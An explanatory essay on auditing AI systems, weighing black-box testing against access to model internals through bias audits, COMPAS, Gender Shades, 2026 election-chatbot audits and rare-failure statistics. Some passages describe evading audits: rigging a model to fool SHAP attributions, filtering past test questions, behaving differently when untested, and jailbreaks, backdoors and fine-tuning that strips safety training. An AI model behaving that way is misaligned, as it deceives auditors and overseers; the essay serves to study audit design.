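# Auditing AI systems: is testing from outside enough, or does governance need access to a model's internals?

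## What an AI audit is and what an auditor can be allowed to see

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own public promises. Auditing has a long history in financial accounting and worker safety, but AI auditing is young. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the field to a 2014 article. Early procedures mostly dealt with systems that had a single task, such as sorting job applications or helping with a medical diagnosis. Large language models, which generate text by predicting how a passage continues, are harder to audit because one company trains the model and many others then adapt it to purposes the first may never have considered.

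Every audit needs some access to the system being audited, and the central disagreement over how much is whether testing a model from outside is enough or oversight needs access to its internals. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and opening up a model or its data can expose private information or create security holes. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors have small budgets and scarce expertise, so they look for the access that lets them work efficiently.

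### Audits, benchmarks and a developer's own tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions across 38 subject areas, and a model's score is a percentage. Mökander and colleagues consider such scores useful for an audit, but warn that a model with a strong score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. A score becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a criterion, judges whether the model meets it, and reports the judgement to people who will rely on it.

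*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence, so that others have grounds to trust a claim or to believe that a company meets a standard. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. The paper uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of a model or a company, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

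Developers evaluate their own models, often with much better access than any outsider has, but these evaluations are not independent. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which the company that decides whether a model is safe to release also wants to release it quickly, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Teams that work closely together also tend to stop voicing doubts.

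Auditors differ in how independent they are of the company. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and from third-party auditors, whom it does not. A regulator, a newspaper or a charity can be a third-party auditor. Many other writers call any independent outsider a "third party", even one the company pays. Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but they may collude with their colleagues, and management can ignore them. Outsiders are more credible but see less.

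An audit before deployment can stop a harm before it reaches anyone, but auditors cannot anticipate everything users will do with the system, so Mökander and colleagues want some monitoring to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company may change a filter or connect a new tool.

### Three layers: the company, the model and the application

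Suppose a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on a language model it rents from a large developer, then sells the tool to employers. If the tool rejects qualified women, where should an auditor look?

Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit. A governance audit examines whether the language model's developer has adequate management procedures, whether it has kept a record of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the language model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. They suggest testing at least four properties: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract private data from the model. An application audit examines whether the screening tool's purpose is lawful and fits what the developer says the model is for, and then how the tool affects real applicants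 over time.

They place discrimination mainly in the application layer because what counts as unjust treatment varies with the setting and the jurisdiction. But audits of different layers inform one another. If the model audit finds that the model handles some dialects badly, the application auditor knows to test CVs written in those dialects, and the results should go back to the developer.

Each layer also needs different access. Application audits can often manage with queries and public documents. Model audits need the model and its training data. Governance audits need the most access, including to premises, internal documents and staff. Mökander and colleagues, following an older typology, call governance audits "white-box auditing". Most of the later literature uses "white-box" to mean access to the inside of the model, so a "white-box audit" in a paper on corporate governance may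 not have involved examining the model's internals.

### Accountability and assurance

Whether an audit makes an AI company accountable depends on the arrangements around it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

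Those consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens notes that audit offices can usually expose waste but not punish it, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. But consequences must be possible, or the actor is merely handing out information. Bovens also does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it.

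New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also make information about the audit public. This provides transparency, but the law also creates accountability because a city department can enforce it, with penalties that Cen and Alur list as up to $1,500 per instance.

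Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe or has some other property people need. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts it with auditing, which it describes as more punitive and aimed at finding what is wrong with a system and which rules it breaks. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to provide assurance, which they divide into four levels. At the lowest, an auditor tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts the company's statements. At the highest, which they considered infeasible in January 2026, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception.

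An audit can achieve accountability or assurance without achieving the other. An auditor who shows that the screening tool marks down women has given a regulator enough to demand an explanation and perhaps to fine someone, though nobody may yet know why the tool does it or what else is wrong with it. A team of specialists inside the developer might become rightly confident that the model is safe, yet have no power to make the company answer for anything. Assurance requires much stronger evidence than accountability in Bovens's sense, because it has to cover cases that nobody has tried yet rather than past conduct. Many disagreements about access are really about which of the two goals an audit is meant to serve.

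### What the auditor of a hiring model sees

The usual names for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI, and others have built on its scheme. To see what each kind of access provides, suppose the screening tool takes a CV, returns a score between 0 and 1, and recommends interviewing everyone who scores above 0.7.

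An auditor can carry out some checks without access to the tool. New York's rules favour historical data, which means the auditor uses the employer's records to calculate what share of each group the tool selected. If it selected 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, the women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. But the records cover only people who applied, and they may lack the applicants' sex or race.

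**Black-box access** lets the auditor choose the inputs and see the outputs, but nothing else. The auditor can now submit the same CV twice, changing only the name. If *x* and *x′* are the two versions and *s* is the score, then *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*) is the effect of the name on that CV's score, and the average over many pairs shows whether the effect is systematic. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. It gives direct evidence about the system that employers use, but the test does not show why the scores differ, and the auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of all possible CVs. In practice, black-box access sometimes includes extras, such as the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

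**Grey-box access** adds some internal information. A language model computes a probability for each word or word-piece that could come next, and an auditor might see those probabilities. If the tool returns only "invite" or "reject" and gives the same answer to both versions of the CV, the probabilities could still show that "invite" had a 95 per cent chance with one name and 60 per cent with the other. The auditor might also see some of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular input.

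**White-box access** means full access to the model, including its parameters, also called weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. Unlike activations, weights don't change from one CV to the next. The auditor can also compute gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number of interest, showing how much the score would rise or fall after a tiny increase in that number. The slope for a weight *θ* is written ∂*s*/∂*θ*. Slopes with respect to the input help an auditor search for the small changes to a CV that move the score most, with far less guesswork than trial and error.

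White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a small set of new examples. An auditor of the hiring model could do this to test whether a bias the developer suppressed would return once an employer adapts the tool to its own past hires. Casper and colleagues describe a variant, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any white-box analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

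**Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff. With it, the auditor might learn that the firm tuned its screening tool on ten years of decisions by managers who rarely hired women, or that an internal test had found the gap and the firm released the tool anyway. The auditor could not learn that second fact from the model's weights. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on other development choices, so the auditor may have reason to suspect the tool from its data but cannot determine from the data alone what it does.

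Outside-the-box access is therefore a different kind of access from white-box access, not a higher level of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about the model, and treat time as a third quantity. An auditor who has all of a model's weights for four days may learn less than one who has a good query interface for two months. The paper reports that two outside evaluators, the company Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

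### Hooks that read and hooks that change

In programming, a hook is a place where outside code can attach to a running system. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that developers build "audit hooks" into models so that a regulator could trace a decision to the internal components that produced it. The term can also cover any point at which an auditor can read or change something, whether text or weights.

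A span is a continuous stretch of text in a prompt, an answer or the training data. Suppose the screening tool rejects an applicant and gives "limited leadership experience" as the reason. A span-level hook would let the auditor trace that phrase back to its cause, which might be a line in the CV, documents in the training data, or particular activations when the model generated the phrase.

A parameter-level hook attaches to the model's weights. The auditor could use it to investigate which of these billions of numbers lower the score when a CV mentions a women's football team, and what would happen if those numbers were changed. Researchers call the search for such causes attribution. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses both tracing an output to the internal components that caused it and tracing a behaviour to the weight changes that fine-tuning made.

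In the basic causal test, an auditor runs the model on two CVs that differ only in the name. The auditor then inserts one component's activation from the second run into the first and checks whether the score moves towards the second CV's score. If it does, that component accounts for part of the difference in scores. The test interferes with the model for only one run and leaves the tool that employers use unchanged, so it still counts as reading.

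A hook that changes the model has a lasting effect. The auditor, or the developer on the auditor's instructions, might edit the weights so that the name no longer affects the score. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) observes that current methods for explaining a model's internals rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes a system that would let experts in a field question a model and order a correction without knowing how AI works. For the hiring tool, that expert might be an employment lawyer.

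A mistaken reading of the model produces a bad report, which somebody can challenge, but a mistaken edit changes how every later applicant is treated, possibly in ways that nobody has tested. Editing also muddles the roles in Bovens's scheme, because an auditor who has changed the model is partly judging their own work.

Being able to read a model's internals doesn't guarantee good evidence either. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, varying only the evidence supplied with each passage. Some packages included readings from inside a second model, such as internal features linked to spans of the passage. Reports written with these packages cited about 10 pieces of evidence each, compared with about 4 when the evidence came from the surface of the text. Yet human reviewers scored them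 lower for tying claims to the passage, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 4.52. When Yoo supplied internal readings from a different passage, the reports cited almost as many of them, and 39 of the 60 were largely right about the policy but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence. A human specialist might have noticed the swap, and interpreting a policy text differs from finding a fault in a model. But the experiment shows that a report can easily cite internal readings that don't support its claims.

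### Three positions

Casper and colleagues and Sengupta and colleagues argue that rigorous oversight requires access to the model's internals, because tests of inputs and outputs miss too much and don't explain enough. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and already yields firm evidence about a system's behaviour, so auditors should get more access only when a particular question requires it. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making, so an auditor who studies only a model, however deeply, can still reach the wrong conclusion.

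## The case that testing from outside can hold developers to account

Researchers could prove discrimination without knowing what the decision-makers were thinking long before there was software to audit. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs, assigning the names at random. Employers called back about 50 per cent more often when the name sounded white than when it sounded African American. The researchers didn't need to interview the managers, who might have lied or not known their own reasons.

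Supporters of outside testing want to treat AI systems the same way. In Bovens's sense of accountability, the developer has to provide the explanation, so the auditor only needs enough evidence to demand one. Software is also easier to test than a manager. Cen and Alur note that auditing a firm's human recruiters would require gathering them all to evaluate test applications, and the recruiters could skew the outcome by hiding their real preferences. A screening tool can score the same applications thousands of times at little cost.

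### Why test the trained model

Cen and Alur base their argument on the point that the same training data can produce many different models. The same training procedure can too, because the weights may start from different values. An auditor can therefore learn what the company has deployed only from the trained model.

An auditor can still learn from the data and the procedure. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking its news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have pushed Facebook to justify that weighting. But an auditor could not have worked out from the formula alone what the feed would show people.

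Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, make a similar case about source code, which they say is often neither sufficient nor necessary for showing that a process is fair. It is not sufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. With machine learning the code explains even less, since it contains the learning method and not the rule the system learned from the data. Someone turned down by a bank may also wonder whether the bank applied the published rule to their case.

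Outsiders often don't need source code to check a company's conduct, because they can use cryptography instead. A company can publish a commitment, a short string of characters computed from its secret decision rule. The string doesn't disclose the rule, but the company can't later substitute another rule without being caught. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can then show that it applied the committed rule to a particular case without disclosing the rule. Kroll and colleagues call the goal "procedural regularity", meaning that the company applies the same announced set of rules to everyone. They add that the rules may still be bad.

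Neither argument settles the choice between black-box and white-box access. Weights are not source code. They contain the learned rule itself, and an auditor who has them is examining the trained model just as much as one who sends it queries. Cen and Alur accept that access to the weights is strictly stronger. Their reasons for treating black-box access as the starting point are mostly practical:

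- It exposes the fewest trade secrets and the least private data.
- The same test works on any architecture, so an auditor can compare rival products and repeat the test when a developer replaces its model.
- The auditor can test a system before release, and on situations that have not yet arisen.
- It takes less money and less technical skill.

They conclude that black-box access is the necessary minimum but is not always enough. It cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not give an injured person what they need to seek redress. For such cases, they would add other evidence, such as output probabilities or what is known about related open models. They think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary.

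They claim too much when they write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the same system the public uses and the system treats the auditor like any other user. A cryptographic commitment could show that the company had not swapped the model after the audit, but not that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

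### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur use hypothesis testing to determine how much evidence an auditor should have before accusing a company. Hypothesis testing is the standard statistical method for deciding whether data contradict an assumption.

Let *g*(*f*) measure how far a system *f* breaks a requirement, so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. A hiring tool, for example, might be required to select men and women at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ that differ by no more than a tolerance *η*. Then *g*(*f*) = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| − *η*. Other requirements can be written the same way, such as that similar applicants get similar scores, or that no answer to a given set of prompts exceeds some level of toxicity.

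The auditor begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur treat the null hypothesis as a legal presumption. If the presumption is that the system complies, the burden of proof falls on the auditor, much as it falls on a prosecutor.

Error rates then serve as the standard of proof. A false positive is a finding of violation against a system that complies, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real violation. The auditor sets a maximum rate of false positives, called the significance level, which is often 5 per cent. The best test within that limit is the one with the most power, meaning that it catches the largest share of violations.

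Suppose the screening tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. The impact ratio, which divides the lower rate by the higher, is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. To keep the arithmetic simple, set *η* to zero, so that any difference in the rates counts as a violation. With a significance level of 5 per cent and power of 80 per cent, the number of applicants the auditor needs from each group is roughly

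*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many applicants. Here the auditor needs about 350 men and 350 women, which is a small job for anyone who can query the tool.

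With only 50 applicants from each group, the same test would miss the gap more than four times in five. A company that is presumed compliant therefore has a reason to hand over as little data as it can. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York's hiring law if auditors read the law as presuming compliance. The alternative is to make the null hypothesis that the system breaks the rule, so that the company has to supply enough evidence to reject it.

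A test that presumes compliance may find no violation simply because the test was too small, so a clean result does not confirm that the system complies.

The wording of the requirement can matter even more than the presumption. US employment regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tool's ratio of 0.75 is only slightly below that threshold, so the auditor would need about 7,100 applicants from each group, at the same error rates, to show that the ratio is below 0.8 and not just below 1.

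The name-swap test needs far fewer CVs, because each CV serves as its own comparison. Suppose that one CV in ten loses its invitation when the auditor changes a man's name to a woman's, and that none gains one. About 80 CVs, each submitted under both names, would then be enough for 80 per cent power. But this test measures only the effect of the name, whereas comparing the selection rates of real applicants also captures everything else that tends to differ between men's and women's CVs, such as career breaks. The auditor needs that broader comparison where the law covers unequal outcomes.

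Any such test also needs assumptions about the inputs, such as who is likely to apply. Cen and Alur doubt that an audit of selection rates needs more than black-box access once the auditor has a realistic set of applicants. Other audits may need more, such as one that checks whether a company has really removed a person's data from a model. Cen and Alur's framing is useful mainly because it lets auditors treat the question of access almost as a calculation. They can state the requirement, the assumptions and the tolerable error rates, then work out whether the available evidence is enough.

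The calculation gets harder when an auditor checks many things at once. Twenty comparisons at the 5 per cent level will produce one false alarm on average in a system with no faults. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits and reused data weaken the statistical guarantees, so an auditor who returns every year needs stricter thresholds or fresh data.

### COMPAS and Gender Shades

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters had less than black-box access, since they could not submit their own cases. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new charges over the following two years. COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend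 as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds for any classifier:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

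In this formula, *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates as high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone as high risk. Even with full access to the program's internals, someone would still have to decide which kind of fairness the law requires.

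The investigation had a clearer effect on courts than on the product. A few weeks later, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS but required a written warning in any sentencing report that contains a score. The warning must mention that studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had a more measurable effect on companies. The researchers tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

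Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, checked whether the three firms had improved. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4 per cent for Amazon and 22.5 per cent for Kairos.

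The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that naming the firms helped. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in the first round, so they may have been improving too. IBM's new version still misclassified about 17 per cent of darker-skinned women. Still, the auditors had obtained a large correction from three companies using only queries and publicity. They did not have to explain why the products failed, because the companies could find out themselves.

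### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Chatbots are harder to test than face classifiers because they can answer the same question in many ways. Voting rules are a good subject for an audit because a state's election office can usually settle which answer is right.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit, collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were questions an ordinary voter might have, and the other five contained false or misleading claims about elections. The researchers wrote reference answers from official sources in advance. Seven analysts then graded the replies to the ordinary questions, with a language model flagging possible errors.

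In English, 29 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues judged that 12 per cent could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84 per cent. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 64 per cent. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish. Someone testing only in English would have missed that gap, though finding it required no special access.

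Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English. With that many questions, a 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance, but a five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could easily be. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, although a model may answer differently on another try, and they advise treating the differences as indicative.

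A more serious objection is that the auditors reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which programmers use to build their own products. As de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge, such an interface may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company adds to its consumer chatbot. A company can fairly reply that voters use a different system from the one the auditors graded.

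The same problem came up in January 2024, when about 50 experts, including election officials, tested five models through developer interfaces for the AI Democracy Projects (2024). They rated half the answers inaccurate. PBS reported that four of the five models wrongly stated that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election. In the Las Vegas Sun, the testers conceded that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but pointed out that many other services rely on these interfaces.

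That is a good defence of a claim about the underlying model, but not of a claim about ChatGPT or Claude as voters use them. The obvious remedy is to test the consumer product, as de la Fuente and colleagues did by hand for Meta's chatbot, which has no comparable interface for developers. Access to the weights would not settle the dispute, because the instructions and filters added to the product are not part of the weights. On this question, someone testing the product can therefore have better evidence than a specialist with access to the whole model.

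Even the consumer product may not give everyone the same answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research at MIT into how chatbots answer different voters. De la Fuente and colleagues sent every question with no account and no earlier conversation, which is not how many people use a chatbot.

Other audits produced very different figures:

- States United's *AI and Elections* put factual errors by ChatGPT at 8.2 per cent in autumn 2025 and at zero that winter. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90 per cent of questions about races for governor.
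- The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate was 90 per cent.
- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

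These audits tested different models at different times, with different questions and definitions of failure. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but a company could cite the zero and a critic the 90 per cent, and both would be quoting an outside audit. Black-box access makes measurement easy, so it matters a great deal whether the auditor fixed the criteria before seeing the answers.

It is also hard to show that the audits changed anything. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on information about registration, deadlines and polling places that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. OpenAI presented this as part of its own preparations for the vote, so the change cannot simply be credited to an audit. The tests did check the companies' promises. Nine days after the announcement, Schaul and Duncan reported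 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with suppliers of election information had not prevented significant errors.

### Harm, cause and intent

The case for outside testing is strongest when the harm lies in the output itself. A false registration deadline misleads a voter regardless of what happened inside the model. If a rule forbids a hiring tool from selecting women at a much lower rate than men, the selection rates are the most direct evidence of whether it complies. A suspicious pattern in the tool's activations would be weaker evidence, because it might never affect a decision.

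Outside tests can also catch harms whose causes are not in the software. Kroll and colleagues trust accountability designed into a system from the start more than tools added after it is finished. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that bias often comes from broader social processes, so even careful design cannot guarantee a fair result, and auditing for discrimination has to continue. If past employers promoted fewer women, a tool that learns from career histories can disadvantage women without any fault in its code. Auditors would miss this gap if they only inspected the code, but they would find it by comparing outcomes for men and women.

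Requirements about the worst case are harder to test. If a rule says a model must never give a dangerous answer, testers can prove a violation by finding one such answer, but they can't prove compliance however many safe answers they collect, and they can easily miss rare failures.

Testing from outside can answer some questions about cause but not others. The name-swap test shows whether the name made the difference, which is often the deciding question in discrimination cases. Query access is enough to establish this for anything the auditor can vary. It doesn't show where the tool picked up the pattern or which part of the model carries it. Some traits are also hard to vary cleanly because they show up throughout a CV, such as a career spent in a profession where most people are women.

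Cen and Alur note that under much of US law, culpability depends partly on intent, and that an auditor can't learn the developers' reasoning from the trained model. An outside test of Facebook's feed might have shown that it promoted posts that made people angry, but neither the test nor the model's weights could have shown that the company's own data scientists had noticed the problem in 2019. The public learned that from a whistleblower in 2021. Questions of intent therefore justify reading a company's documents and interviewing its staff, but they don't justify access to the model's internals.

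Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the excuse, which a developer may offer, that nobody can know why its system behaves as it does. People can understand a system through its purpose, inputs and effects, and somebody decided that it was fit for use. A regulator can ask that person what evidence they based the decision on.

Outside testing often can't supply a remedy. Cen and Alur accept that a company can't learn from a failed hypothesis test how to correct the fault, and that a rejected applicant can't learn from it whether the tool made a mistake in their case. For the applicant, they suggest more local tests that vary the details of that one case. Not learning the correction from the test matters less for a company that is able and willing to find the cause itself, as the makers of the face classifiers apparently were.

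A developer that only wants to pass the next audit might add a filter to its chatbot that catches the questions in last year's test. Another might retrain its chatbot to look up every state's current rules. Both chatbots would then pass that test, and an outside auditor could tell them apart only by asking something the filter doesn't cover.

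## The case for access to the model's internals

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that audits based on queries and a little documentation miss too much to count as rigorous. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had been of this kind. They also argued that a weak audit can do harm, because a clean report may lead the public or a regulator to believe that nobody needs to look further.

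### What queries miss

One problem with testing from outside is that there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Twenty yes-or-no details on a CV, such as a career break or a foreign degree, give more than a million combinations, and a chatbot accepts any text. An auditor therefore has to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues say that tests chosen this way have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

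The guesses also depend on the auditor's concerns. An auditor who worries about names will test names and may never learn that the hiring tool marks down applicants from one college. Cen and Alur's hypothesis tests don't protect against this, because their error rates hold only for the kind of inputs the auditor sampled.

An auditor who can only query the whole system can't study its parts separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model won't answer it or because a filter catches it, and the two look the same from outside. The difference matters if a customer later buys the model without the filter. But testing the parts separately doesn't necessarily require access to the model's internals, since the developer could switch the filter off and let the auditor query the model directly.

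Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations drawn from outputs alone. The reasons a language model gives for an answer often don't match the process that produced it. Tools that infer the reasons by varying the input can mislead too, and a company can exploit them. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of SHAP, a widely used tool that scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a decision. A company can rig a model so that SHAP attributes its decisions to harmless features while the model relies on a sensitive one. The name-swap test avoids this problem but covers only the details the auditor thought to change.

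Cen and Alur accept that a failed test doesn't show a developer how to fix the fault. Casper and colleagues warn that training the model on the examples it got wrong may hide the problem without removing it. Researchers have undone nearly all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

### What deeper access makes possible

Casper and colleagues list the methods that each kind of access permits. In the table below, each of the first four rows also includes the methods in the rows above it.

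| Access | Methods it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Fixed test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model; automated searches that need only outputs |
| Grey-box, with output probabilities | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Searches guided by gradients; attacks on activations; study of internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
| Full white-box | Copying the weights |
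| Outside-the-box | Review of training data, development methods and source code; tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

Auditors could therefore use every method that looks inside the model while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The table covers only what is possible, not how well each method works.

Gradients replace much of the trial and error in a search for failures. This works very well on images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. Text is harder because words can't be adjusted slightly, so the search has to rely on approximations. It can still find failures triggered by apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type. An auditor can also alter the activations directly to see whether any internal state leads to the forbidden answer. Finding no such state is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search through prompts, though any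 state the auditor does find may be one that no real text would produce.

The advantage is smaller for language models than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box searches are competitive, and that people write some of the most effective attacks themselves. They also report that researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, by using gradients on an open model and then trying the same text on the closed ones. An outside auditor can use this method to get some of the benefits of white-box access.

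Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts represent and do, might help to show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. Queries could show only that it hadn't done so in the conversations tested. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but an auditor will rarely get that result, because a capable model's activations usually encode what a user has just said. Finding that information doesn't show that the model uses it to flatter anyone.

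Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. If a model refuses to help with a crime, an auditor can't tell from the refusals whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. A short round of fine-tuning may bring the ability back. This matters most when the weights are public or customers can fine-tune the model, because users could then do the same.

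### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the auditor needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. To exclude a failure that happens once in a million tries, an auditor needs about three million clean tests. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million, and none of the others can fail.

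Published evaluations are usually much smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite one that found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the formula above, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur once the public uses a model. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about 100 times a day.

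An auditor could run three million tests for $30,000 if each cost one cent. Grading them is harder, since an automatic grader that wrongly flags one answer in a thousand would raise 3,000 false alarms for people to check. For a one-in-a-billion failure, the auditor would need three billion tests. The bound on the failure rate also holds only for the mix of inputs the auditor used, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps searching for the one prompt that works.

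Outsiders can do better than simple counting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that a given question will draw out the unwanted behaviour, which an auditor can estimate by asking the question many times. Much of the risk after release comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so the method measures how the highest probabilities in a sample rise as more questions are added, and extrapolates to the number of questions the public will ask. The forecast is reliable only if that trend continues beyond the sample.

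### Estimating rare failures with more access

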